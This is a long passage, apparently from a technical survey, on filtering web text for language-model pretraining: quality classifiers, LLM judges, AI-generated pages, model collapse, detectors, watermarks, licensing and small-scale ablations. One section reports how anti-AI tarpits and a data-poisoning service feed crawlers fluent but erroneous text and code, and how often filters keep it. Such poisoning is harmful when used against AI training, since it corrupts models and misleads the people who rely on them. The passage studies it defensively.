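Nait Saada and colleagues also ran a test in which they lowered the quality of text in a controlled way, by shuffling its words. Models trained on clean text predicted the shuffled text better than models trained on shuffled text did, apparently because clean text is easier to learn from. The researchers found no such pattern in pages sorted by the classifier's score, and they conclude that the score has more to do with style and subject than with this kind of quality.

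FineWeb-Edu's classifier has no reference set, so the calculation doesn't directly apply to it. But its rubric gives higher scores to school material, and MMLU and ARC consist largely of school and university questions. The gains on those tests show that the filter finds text useful for exams, which is narrower than finding good text in general.

### Fluent errors and generated nonsense

Some website owners now deliberately feed AI crawlers bad text, which also happens to test the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds of tool for doing this. A crawler tarpit traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, often containing grammatical fragments that make no sense together. Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service, supplies text and code that read normally but contain errors.

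Nonsense can easily satisfy rules about the surface of a text. Zhang and colleagues copied the page layout of one blogger's tarpit and filled it with text from a simple word-chain program. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages and C4's kept 49.2%. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, FineWeb's figure fell to 16.4%. DCLM's pipeline, which includes the fastText classifier, kept practically none of the pages with or without that punctuation, so a learned classifier is a good defence against such nonsense. Little of it seems to get through so far. In two crawls with over 443 million FineWeb documents, they found one page from Nepenthes, a well-known tarpit.

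Errors are harder for classifiers to catch when the text is fluent. The researchers checked 158 of Poison Fountain's texts by hand and found mistakes in 70% of them. Yet DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the service's texts above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the service's texts an average score of 1.21, only slightly above the 1.14 for pages from FineWeb and far below the cutoff of 3. Most of the texts imitate technical documentation, which the classifiers may favour whether or not it is correct. DCLM's full pipeline kept only 0.1% of the texts, but it removes almost as large a share of real documentation.

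The results for code are more worrying. StarCoder2's pipeline, which checks the form of the code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's files and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Of Poison Fountain's files, 66.5% contained defects before filtering and 65.2% afterwards, so the filter barely changed the share of defective files. It is unclear whether a scorer like Seed-Coder's would do better, since readable code can still be wrong.

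Asking a large model directly about errors didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions for finding defects that their human annotators had received. The models' agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.16 and 0.57. The three annotators reached 0.92 with one another on a similar scale. A model that can use a search engine or run the code might do much better, but this is far more expensive than reading the page once.

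### Whether the filters prefer AI-generated text

A filter that rewards clear structure and an even tone could favour text written by language models over text written by people. This would matter a great deal, because the builder adopted the filter partly to cope with the growing amount of AI-generated text on the web.

DCLM's classifier has the most obvious reason to do so. As *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out, it was trained on AI-generated instruction data as examples of good text, and this data makes up half of its positive examples. In the previous section's formula for AI-style pages, a / (a + w), a and w are their shares of the positive and negative examples. Here a = 0.5, so an ideal classifier would give such pages a score close to 1 if the negative examples contained hardly any AI text. With fresh negative examples, of which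 24% are AI-generated, the score would still be 0.68, while a human-written page equally typical of the human-written text in both sets would score 0.40. The real effect is presumably smaller, because an article by a 2026 model differs in style from GPT-4's answers of 2023.

Filters like FineWeb-Edu's don't have a preference for model-like prose built into their examples, but the language model that judges quality may still favour prose that resembles its own. The older method can use a fresh web sample to correct for a style becoming more common. These filters lack that correction, because a page earns the same points under a rubric however common its style has become.

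Direct measurements are scarce. The restyling experiment shows that AI rewrites outscore the originals, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from AI authorship and how much from Wikipedia's style. Poison Fountain's results are even harder to use, because some of its output reads like human prose with a few facts changed, such as a baseball report about a team that doesn't exist.

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) compared human comments on online videos with comments that language models wrote on the same videos. The researchers joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran them through a typical filtering pipeline. Both kinds received similar educational scores, which were low, as one would expect of video comments. On a separate quality scale, scores for AI comments clustered in the middle and varied less than scores for human comments.

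If the same held for web pages, the threshold would determine whether the filter favours human or AI pages. Suppose human and AI scores both follow bell curves with the same average, but AI scores vary half as much. The thresholds below are in standard deviations of the human scores.

| Threshold | Human pages kept | AI pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below average | 69% | 84% |
| 1.28 above average | 10% | 0.5% |

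A loose filter would then favour AI text and a strict one would favour human text, even if both kinds of text had the same average score. This is a reason to measure whole distributions of scores, but it isn't evidence about what today's filters do, because video comments are a poor substitute for articles.

The rules earlier in the pipeline don't keep AI text out. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites whose prose is mostly AI-generated, using only pages that had passed a version of Dolma's surface rules. Such sites made up 2.0% of the sample in late 2022 and 20.9% in early 2026. This doesn't show that the rules let AI text through more readily than human text, because the share of such sites was growing on the web as a whole.

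### What search ranking adds

Researchers have spent longer studying a similar preference in search engines. Several found that dense retrievers, programs that match queries to passages by meaning, rank AI rewrites above human passages that convey the same information. One proposed explanation was that AI text is more predictable (has lower perplexity) and language models inherently favour predictable text.

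*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested this by comparing retrievers before and after their final training. Before that training, some favoured human text and others favoured AI text, often depending on the dataset. Contriever, for example, scored 27.7 out of 100 on human scientific passages and 22.7 on AI rewrites. After training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries with relevant passages, it scored 24.0 on the human passages and 31.0 on the rewrites. The other retrievers also favoured AI text after this training. Perplexity explained little, because the retrievers' own measure of it agreed with relevance only about as often as chance.

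A search engine judges whether a passage fits a query, and the rewrites came from the older model Llama 2, so this result isn't evidence about quality filters. It does suggest a problem to check for in them. MS MARCO dates from before ChatGPT, so examples written by people can still produce a preference for AI text. A builder therefore can't rule out that preference by showing that people wrote all the positive examples.

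### If fluent AI text is good training data

A preference for AI text might not be a fault, since a builder may not care who wrote a page if it is good training data. Nemotron-CC deliberately adds 1.9 trillion rewritten tokens, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes such text as a response to the shortage of usable web pages. Hugging Face noticed that phrases typical of ChatGPT became much more common in recent crawls, but the models trained on those crawls were not drastically harmed.

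This defence is strongest for rewrites, which start from a selected page and are supposed to keep its facts. An AI article on moving a beehive, generated from a title alone, may only repeat what many other articles say, and a beekeeper may not have checked it. Variety could also suffer. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, small sets of AI comments were about as varied as human ones, but the AI comments lost variety faster as the sets grew, and a training corpus is a very large set. A builder can still include plenty of AI text, but should decide how much and what kind. If a filter has an unmeasured preference, the builder can't control either.

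### Checks on a filter that uses an LLM judge

A builder can extend the restyling test to find out what the classifier responds to by making four versions of each of 1,000 random pages: one with only the menus and repetition removed, one in Wikipedia's style, one in the style of a chatty forum post, and one with deliberate factual errors. If the cleaned version gains as much as the Wikipedia version, clutter was lowering the original's score. If the chatty version gains too, the classifier probably likes AI prose in general. If the beekeeper's page keeps its score when its steps are reversed, the classifier isn't measuring correctness. With 1,000 pages, an estimate that 6% cross the threshold has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. Having people restyle about 50 pages by hand would help separate the effect of the style from the effect of AI authorship.

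He and Govindan's method could be used to test how AI authorship itself affects a quality classifier's scores. They had a language model briefly describe a web page, then gave only the description to the same model in a fresh session and had it write a new page. Running the classifier on both pages would show which scores higher when the subject is the same. The test should use current models, since a classifier may score their text differently from GPT-4's.

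For human spot ratings, the builder should choose pages at random within each score, weight the results by how common each score is in the corpus, and include extra pages near the threshold. If the difference between the human and judge scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point, the average difference has a standard error of 0.14 points with 50 pages and 0.05 with 400. Raters should separately answer how many points the rubric gives the page and whether the page is correct. A student can apply the rubric to the beekeeper's page, but judging correctness requires someone who knows the subject, in this case a beekeeper who can tell whether the method works.

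Scores by date of crawl can show whether the filter is letting in more AI text over time. For each crawl, compare the share of AI text before and after filtering:

enrichment = AI share among kept pages / AI share among all pages

A value above 1 means that the filter concentrates AI text. The builder can estimate the shares with a detector or, more crudely, by counting typical phrases such as "rich tapestry", but has to repeat the calculation on crawls from before ChatGPT. Suppose the phrases appear on 2% of all pages and 6% of kept pages in 2026, an enrichment of 3. If the figures for 2019 were 0.2% and 0.5%, the filter already favoured such prose by a factor of 2.5, so most of its apparent preference for AI text is unrelated to AI.

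This check needs a detector that recognises text from recent models. He and Govindan's method, which uses an open detector, missed every test site that they generated with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, while a commercial detector from Pangram caught all the recent AI pages in a smaller trial. With the open detector, enrichment could seem to fall in the newest crawls only because the AI text had become harder to recognise. Running Pangram's detector on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, but a few thousand pages from each side of the threshold are enough for this check.

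## Filtering by where, when and by whom a text was written

Before paying to find AI-generated text, a model builder should ask whether it needs removing. The main argument for removing it is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses this term for what happens when each model learns from the previous one's output. Rare content disappears first, and later models drift towards a narrow range of output that hardly resembles the original text.

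Models trained on other models' text lose rare words mainly by chance. Suppose a beekeeping term appears on one page in a million, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 500,000 pages. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the term, in which case a model trained on those pages can't learn it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of training rounds before a word is forgotten is roughly proportional to its count in the original corpus. A word that occurred 5 times would vanish about 100 times sooner than one that occurred 500 times.

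Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of every passage, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. The models became worse at predicting real articles, but only slightly worse when the training data for each round also included a random tenth of the original text.

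They generated text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so discards variety. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran a similar experiment with several generation methods. After nine rounds, the perplexity of the small model SmolLM2 on real text had risen from 13.4 to 88.9 with beam search, but only to 14.8 with plain random sampling. GPT-2's perplexity rose sharply with both methods, from 29 to 78 with beam search and to 59 with sampling.

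### Adding new text to old

In these experiments, AI text replaced most or all of the earlier text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when AI text is added to the earlier text instead. Its proof covers linear regression, but a simpler case works the same way.

Suppose a model estimates the average honey yield of a hive from T reports by beekeepers. Each report has variance σ², so the estimate has a random error e₁ with variance σ²/T. The model then writes T reports scattered around its estimate, and their average differs from that estimate by a new random error e₂ of the same typical size.

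If the new reports replace the old ones, the second model's error is e₁ + e₂, and every later round adds another full error. After n models,

variance = (σ²/T) × n

If the new reports join the old ones, half of the second model's data is old, so only half of e₂ gets in. The third model takes in a third of e₃, and so on. Variances depend on the squares of these fractions, so

variance = (σ²/T) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

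The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the variance in units of σ²/T, and the last column shows the variance for the same total number of reports if beekeepers had written them all.

| Model | AI reports replace old ones | AI reports join old ones | All reports from beekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10th | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100th | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

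Adding therefore prevents collapse, but it doesn't make the AI reports useful. The tenth model would have done better with only the original T. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same objection, citing work in which accumulated AI data led to a worse final model than real data alone.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error rose each round when each model's output replaced the stories, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to them. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment is weak evidence about human text. In a similar test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when generated pictures were added to the originals, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces.

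The web is closer to the second case. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, people still write new pages, and about three quarters of pages in August 2026 had no AI-generated text. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict, and argues that popular predictions of disaster rest on a misreading of the research. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, in its mathematical setting, even a model trained only on AI text need not collapse if that text comes from a model with stable sources.

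Good average results can hide the loss of rare material. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse would most hurt communities with little text online, because their writing is rare and rare material is lost first. They don't measure this effect, but it fits the mathematics of collapse.

### Why selection matters more than authorship

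Selected AI text can improve training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of over 1,000 models, found that a mix of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone when the data budget was large. Rephrased text alone was no faster, and AI-written textbooks alone gave notably worse results in many subjects. Nemotron-CC's rewritten pages also helped. In both cases the builders chose what to include, so the results don't show that the web's unselected 24% is harmless.

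Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied the choosing itself. They call whatever accepts or rejects AI output a verifier. Let p be the share of AI answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the kept data if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

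The theory assumes two possible answers and unlimited data. Under those assumptions, a model trained on the kept answers is always right if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below a limit, and always wrong if it is above. The limit is 50% without a verifier. A verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%.

Their experiments showed the same pattern, but less sharply. A small model learned to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. When it generated 50 answers to a problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but its top-ranked answer was right only 19% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that generated them. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled.

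A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama 3 select from news summaries written by Llama 2. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selection worked about as well as a random one. A builder should therefore have people check a sample and measure φ and ψ before trusting an LLM judge.

The formula also shows how little some existing filters verify. Zhang and colleagues found that StarCoder2's filter reduced the share of defective code files only from 66.5% to 65.2%. This implies a ψ/φ of 0.94 and a limit of 51%, barely better than using no verifier.

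Over many rounds of retraining, a model takes on the verifier's mistakes. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own output, the model produced clearer digits if a verifier had filtered that output, and badly degraded ones if not. But their analysis of linear regression shows that the model's estimates end up matching the verifier's. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast this happens but not the final estimates.

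If the result of training depends mainly on which texts are selected, losing human quality signals is a bigger problem for a corpus builder than the arrival of AI text. A builder who knows which beekeeping advice works can use a good page whoever wrote it, but one without that knowledge could pick bad advice even from a web written entirely by people. If every builder uses similar LLM judges, their corpora will drift towards those judges' mistakes unless outside evidence, such as a reader's report that their bees died, corrects them.

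One weakness of this inference is that Feng and colleagues worked on tasks with known answers, whereas links and votes did little for the filters in the experiments described earlier, so losing them would do little harm. The conclusion holds for signals that contain real evidence of whether a text is right or useful. Nobody seems to have tested it by removing such signals from a corpus and, separately, adding AI text to the same corpus. When a builder has no such evidence about a page, knowing its origin is a rough substitute.

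### A cutoff before ChatGPT

The easiest way to exclude AI text is to use only pages crawled before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, FineWeb stores a crawl date with every document and offers each crawl separately, so applying the cutoff takes almost no computing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers 71 Common Crawl archives from January 2019 to August 2026, of which 35 predate ChatGPT. The commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, which suggests that these 35 archives contain very little AI text.

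The crawl date is reliable because the saved text must have existed when the crawler fetched it, whereas a page's owner can print any date on it. But a cutoff by crawl date also removes older pages that the crawler found late. For example, a cutoff before 2024 drops a page written in 2015 if Common Crawl first fetched it in 2024. A dataset builder can look for an earlier copy in another archive, and should use that copy because the owner may have since had a chatbot rewrite the page.

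The larger drawback is that the model learns nothing in training about events, laws, software or hive diseases later than 2022. A search tool can supply some of this when the model answers a question, but the model's training may not cover enough of a new subject to search well, and the amount of missing information grows every year.

A compromise is to keep the old text and add a limited amount of new text. If 30% of the corpus comes from the 2026 web and 24% of those pages contain AI text, such pages make up about 7% of the whole corpus. The builder can then spend money and care on the new part alone.

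### What a detector leaves behind

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-generated pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. Its usefulness depends on how common AI text is among the pages it checks. The table shows the results for 10,000 pages.

| AI share before | AI pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Flags that are right | AI share of kept pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2,160 | 152 | 93% | 3.1% |
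| 6% | 540 | 188 | 74% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% | 0.1% |

The detector does well when 24% of pages are AI-generated, roughly the share on the web in August 2026, but when only 1% are, it removes two human pages for every AI page. Builders should therefore use it only on the parts of the corpus where AI text is common, and not on parts where it is rare, such as old crawls.

Detectors that a builder can run for free do worse than this on real web pages. The open Pangram model's threshold falsely flagged 1% of human text in a benchmark, but its false-positive rates on old web pages were several times higher (see the section on links). The next table combines those rates with the August 2026 estimates from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, assuming that the detector catches 72.5% of AI pages in both groups.

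| Pages | AI share before | Flags that are right | Human pages lost | AI share of kept pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 89% | 4.5% | 12% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 39% | 28.5% | 9% |

In a benchmark, the detector caught only 36% of AI text in other languages. Even if it never flagged a human-written page, filtering would lower the AI share of pages in those languages from 17% to about 11.5%.

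Pangram's commercial detector is much better. On the main English benchmark, it missed 4% of the AI texts that the open model caught and 36% of those that the open model missed, so it caught about 87% overall. With almost no false alarms, it would leave about 4% AI text in a corpus that started at 24%. But most of the benchmark's text is from 2023, so the result could differ for current models. Checking 10 million sites would also cost more than $10 million, at the previous section's estimate of over $1 per site.

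Even a perfect detector could show only whether a language model helped write a text, not whether someone who knows the subject wrote or checked it. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of texts that people had written together with a language model. If a beekeeper writes from 20 years of experience and has a chatbot tidy the grammar, a strict filter removes the page along with AI-generated articles that no beekeeper has read.

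### Judging sites and weighting pages

Combining results from several pages of a site reduces these errors. If errors on different pages were independent, a detector with the English error rates above could check 15 pages per site and label the site AI-written when at least 8 were flagged. It would catch 97% of fully AI-written sites and mislabel fewer than one in a million human-written sites.

Real errors aren't independent, because a layout that causes a detector error on one page does so across the site. He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, tried a more careful version. They dropped pages that were mostly lists, links or tables, scored at least 15 of the remaining pages per site, and trained a classifier on how the scores were distributed. It sorted all 120 test sites correctly, but wrongly flagged 16 of 1,315 sites (1.2%) that Common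 Crawl had last visited before ChatGPT's release. It also flagged 358 of 4,938 sites first crawled after the release. At the same error rate, about 57 of those flags would be wrong, so roughly five in six would be right.

The method is weak on sites that mix human and AI pages, and the newest models can defeat it, as He and Govindan found with their later version.

A builder can also use detector scores to decide how often each text appears in training, so that a wrongly suspected page appears less often instead of disappearing. Drayson and colleagues trained a small detector, adjusted its scores to better match real probabilities, and sampled likely human texts more often. This prevented collapse in GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved the models when there was enough human text. The tests were small and used Wikipedia articles, so they don't show how the method would work on the wider web.

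*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole batches of text instead of single pages. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare phrases appear, and how much three small language models differ in how well they predict the text. A batch gets a high score if its combination of these measures is unusual compared with a sample from before generative AI. Legal text, medical text and code need separate settings because they are repetitive even when people write them. In a small training test, AI text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but removing more text than was AI-generated risked doing harm, which is another reason not to set a detector's threshold too aggressively.

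### Watermarks and signed records

Detection from style is guesswork, but a developer can deliberately add a signal, called a watermark, to a model's text. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the split changes with the preceding words. The developer makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

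Suppose 65% of a watermarked text's words are green, compared with 50% in human text. A human text of 400 words would have about 200 green words, with a standard deviation of 10. A rule that flags texts of this length with at least 240 green words would wrongly flag about one human text in 25,000 and catch 98% of watermarked ones. If somebody rewrites half the words in a watermarked text, its expected count falls to 230, and the rule catches only about one such text in six. An equally strict threshold for 100-word texts does no better, even when the watermarked text hasn't been edited.

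Watermarks also can't identify text from models that don't use them. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can switch the watermark off, and a corpus builder needs each developer's key or access to its checking service to detect the marks. If watermarked models wrote 40% of the web's AI text and half of the marks survived editing, removing every marked page would lower the AI share only from 24% to about 20%. Almost all the removed pages would be AI-written, so a builder who can detect the marks would lose little human writing by filtering on them.

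Signed origin records let honest publishers identify their text. The publisher attaches a statement of who published the text and when, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then check that neither the text nor the statement has changed. If an independent service adds the time, the publisher can't backdate the text.

But the signature shows who vouches for a text, not who wrote it, and a content farm can sign its articles as easily as a newspaper can. Very little existing text has such a record, so dropping unsigned pages would remove most of the web, including the beekeeper's page. Extracting the article from its HTML also changes the file and breaks the signature, so the builder has to check the record before extraction and store the result with the text.

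Simpler records already help if builders keep them. FineWeb stores each page's address and exactly when it was crawled, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to trace a page of generated nonsense back to the capture it came from. FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that surface filters aren't enough, so builders need to check correctness or the provenance of their sources.

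### What a licence includes

AI companies can also pay for text from sources that know who their authors are. Sadeddine and colleagues cite OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp, estimated to be worth $250 million over five years, and another with Reddit. Stack Overflow has signed agreements too. Wikipedia's text is free to use under a licence that requires attribution, but the Wikimedia Foundation sells large companies a faster and better organised feed.

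Licensed text is expensive for the number of tokens it adds to a large corpus. If a $250 million agreement covered 50 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, an AI company would pay $5 per article for 50 billion tokens, less than 1% of Olmo 3's budget of about six trillion tokens. The text's quality, recency or legal safety would have to justify the price.

It may also contain AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. The audit detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. A buyer can ask the publisher to label such articles. A publisher that keeps track of how its staff work can do this far more reliably than a detector.

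A licence to the text doesn't automatically include the judgements that readers and moderators made about it. The full terms of most agreements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover records of those judgements. The table shows what a buyer would gain by asking for these records.

| Source | What the public can already get | What only the owner has |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Posts and net scores, through archives | Who voted, which votes were fake, why moderators removed a post |
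| Stack Overflow | Posts, scores and accepted answers | Who voted, which accounts voted together |
| Wikipedia | Articles, references and nearly every past edit, including reverted ones | Little that a filter needs |
| News publishers | Articles outside the paywall | The full archive, editors' changes, what subscribers read to the end |

Reddit's records would expose fake votes and also show which posts moderators removed as false. Those posts would be useful as negative examples, which builders have few of. Unlike other platforms, Wikipedia makes its most useful record of human judgement public. A builder can see which sentences survived years of editing and which another editor deleted within minutes.

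### Proving that a voter is a person

None of these records can show that a voter is human if the platform doesn't know. Digg closed its beta because it couldn't trust its votes, and stronger checks on accounts are an obvious response to that problem. A proof-of-personhood scheme gives each person one credential, usually after checking an identity document, face or iris, or after other members vouch for them. With suitable cryptography, the person can show a website that their credential is valid without revealing their name, and the site can still refuse a second account from the same person.

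This would stop one person from running 1,000 accounts, but it wouldn't stop people from renting out their credentials or letting an AI agent vote for them. It would also limit the number of fake votes per post more than the number of posts with fake votes. Someone with three rented credentials could push any number of posts over a threshold of 3 karma. So a platform would also have to limit how often each person can vote, or give less weight to people who vote on everything.

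A credential also can't show that the voter read the page. And if people who lack documents or dislike having their eyes scanned stay away, the votes will represent a narrower group than before. A platform could measure this by letting both verified and unverified users vote and comparing which posts each group prefers. The simplest useful result for a corpus builder would be two scores per post, one from all accounts and one from verified people. Votes from before the scheme would stay unverified.

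### What is left for open datasets

Only large companies can afford many of these options. Sadeddine and colleagues consider it inconceivable for now that bloggers and small newspapers will each negotiate with every large AI company, so licensing also favours big publishers. They suggest the Brave browser, which pays site owners a small amount per visit, as a possible model for small sites. An AI company could copy this only if its answers identified their sources.

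A licence to train on text rarely includes permission to give it away, which is an additional problem for anyone building an open dataset. Many site owners also use robots.txt to keep AI crawlers out, and the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs. If the sites that opt out have a larger share of human writing than average, the remaining pages will have a larger share of AI text. For example, if sites with 10% of all pages block the crawler, and only 5% of their pages contain AI text, the AI share of the remaining pages rises from 24% to 26%.

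Open datasets can still use crawls from before ChatGPT, Wikipedia with its edit history, Stack Exchange's public records, and whatever governments, universities and individuals allow crawlers to take. These sources are enough for a large, mostly human corpus about the world up to 2022. For later years, builders of open datasets have to accept more AI text or rely on a few kinds of institution, such as those with .gov and .edu sites, where about 6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. Those sites are unlikely to cover practical topics such as how to move a beehive.

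## Testing a filter by the model it produces, and how strictly to filter

Votes, ratings and crawl dates are indirect evidence about a page. A filter is meant to produce a better model, and builders can test for that directly with an ablation, in which they train otherwise identical models on the output of different filters and compare the results. Full-size training runs cost too much to repeat for every candidate filter, so builders use smaller runs.

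### How well small runs predict large ones

In DCLM, Li and colleagues kept the model's design, the number of training tokens and the training settings the same, and changed only the documents. They tried ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes and compared the scores of the smaller models with those of the largest.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Hours on one H100 GPU | Correlation with the largest model's scores |
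|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | – |

The smallest run takes less than 1% of the largest one's computing time and gives a useful first impression. But with only ten methods, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.96 by the usual formula. Large gaps between good and bad methods can also produce a high correlation even if the small runs put the best three in the wrong order.

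Some tests are useless for small models. With the usual scoring, DCLM's 1.4-billion-parameter models all got about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise reports little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters.

Training settings can hide a filter's benefit, so a builder who tests only one combination could easily reject a good filter. Li and colleagues trained models on three datasets with five combinations of settings. The datasets ranked in the same order each time, but the gaps between them changed. At 6.9 billion parameters, adding the classifier raised the MMLU score from 25.4 to 29.2 with one combination of learning rate and weight decay, and from 25.5 to 38.3 with a better one.

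A source that improves one corpus may make a better one worse. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of a corpus with Wikipedia, books, code, papers and Stack Exchange posts, the CORE score rose by 2.2 points if the remaining web text came from C4 but fell by 1.2 points if it came from DCLM-Baseline.

Reflection tested changes to Beam's data on a series of models of increasing size and expressed each result as compute efficiency:

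efficiency = computation the old recipe would need to reach the new model's error / computation the new model used

If a model trained on data from a new filter reaches a given prediction error after 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the old recipe would have needed 1.2 × 10²¹, the filter's efficiency is 1.2. Reflection treated changes of less than 5% as noise.

A small test can also mislead because it never runs short of good text. If the full run needs 20 trillion tokens and the filter keeps only 10 trillion, the model trains on everything twice. A test run of 20 billion tokens could use new text throughout, which makes a strict filter look better than it would be at full size. Reflection therefore shrank the available text in proportion to the test run, which in this example would leave 10 billion tokens.

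### Why human approval can't replace the test

Asking people to rate a few hundred pages and choosing the filter that best matches their ratings would be much cheaper. Li and colleagues tried this with 16 AI graduate students and professors, who marked 499 random pages as good or bad for training. The instructions described the tests the models would be given and included examples, such as a noodle recipe (good) and an advert for a radio show (bad). Three people rated each page, and all three agreed on 281.

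They then measured how often each filter scored an approved page above a rejected one. The LLM judge AskLLM did so about 82% of the time, and the best and worst fastText classifiers both did so about 73% of the time. But the model trained on AskLLM's selection had a CORE score of only about 28.5, while several fastText classifiers led to scores above 31. Agreement with the raters also had no visible relation to the model's results on most individual tests.

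Li and colleagues suspect that people choose pages that are too similar. The measure may also partly explain the result, because it scores the ranking of all 499 pages, while the filters kept only about the top 15%. A filter can score well by recognising obvious rubbish and still choose badly among the good pages.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that agreement with human judgement doesn't necessarily predict training efficiency, but in its own results Reflection's classifier beat DCLM's on both. On a small set of difficult hand-labelled pages, Reflection's classifier put the good page above the bad one in 91% of pairs, compared with 65% for DCLM's and 52% for FineWeb-Edu's, where 50% is chance. In the ablation, it had 1.35 times the compute efficiency of DCLM's on general web text. The tests that didn't require training a model disagreed about the two older classifiers. DCLM's did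 better on the hand-labelled pages, while FineWeb-Edu's came closer to a ranking by a strong language model (a correlation of 0.37, against 0.02 for DCLM's). Ratings can apparently reveal a large improvement, but they are a poor way to choose between classifiers of similar quality.

### Scoring documents by their effect on the model

If a filter should be judged by the model it produces, it could learn from training results directly. Influence scoring does this by estimating how much training on one document would change the model's error on a target task.

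A training step uses the document's gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on that document would change if each parameter increased slightly. The step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If g_x is the gradient for document x, g_target the gradient for the target task and η the size of the step, then

change in target error ≈ −η × (g_target · g_x)

The dot product g_target · g_x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the sum is positive, training on the document lowers the target error.

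Take a model with only two parameters and a target task of questions about bees, with a gradient of (2, 1). Two documents have these invented gradients:

| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Change in target error if η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper's page | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | −0.03 |
| Shop's page | (1, −3) | 2 − 3 = −1 | +0.01 |

The filter would keep the beekeeper's page and drop the shop's. It doesn't need links or votes to do this, and a page's style matters only as far as it affects learning.

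One weakness of the formula is that it scores each document separately, so a near-copy of the beekeeper's page would also score 3, although a model that has just read the original has little left to learn from it. In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that choosing documents by their joint effect and choosing them by their separate effects led to different selections after about a hundred documents, fewer than a model reads in a single training step. Their method, Group-MATES, trains the model briefly on sample pairs of documents, records how the target error changes, and fits a small model to the results. The small model gives lower scores to documents that resemble ones already chosen.

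They tested it on text that DCLM's classifier had already filtered:

| Selection from DCLM-Baseline | CORE, 0.4 billion parameters | CORE, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| MATES (separate effects) | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES (joint effects) | 23.5 | 30.7 |

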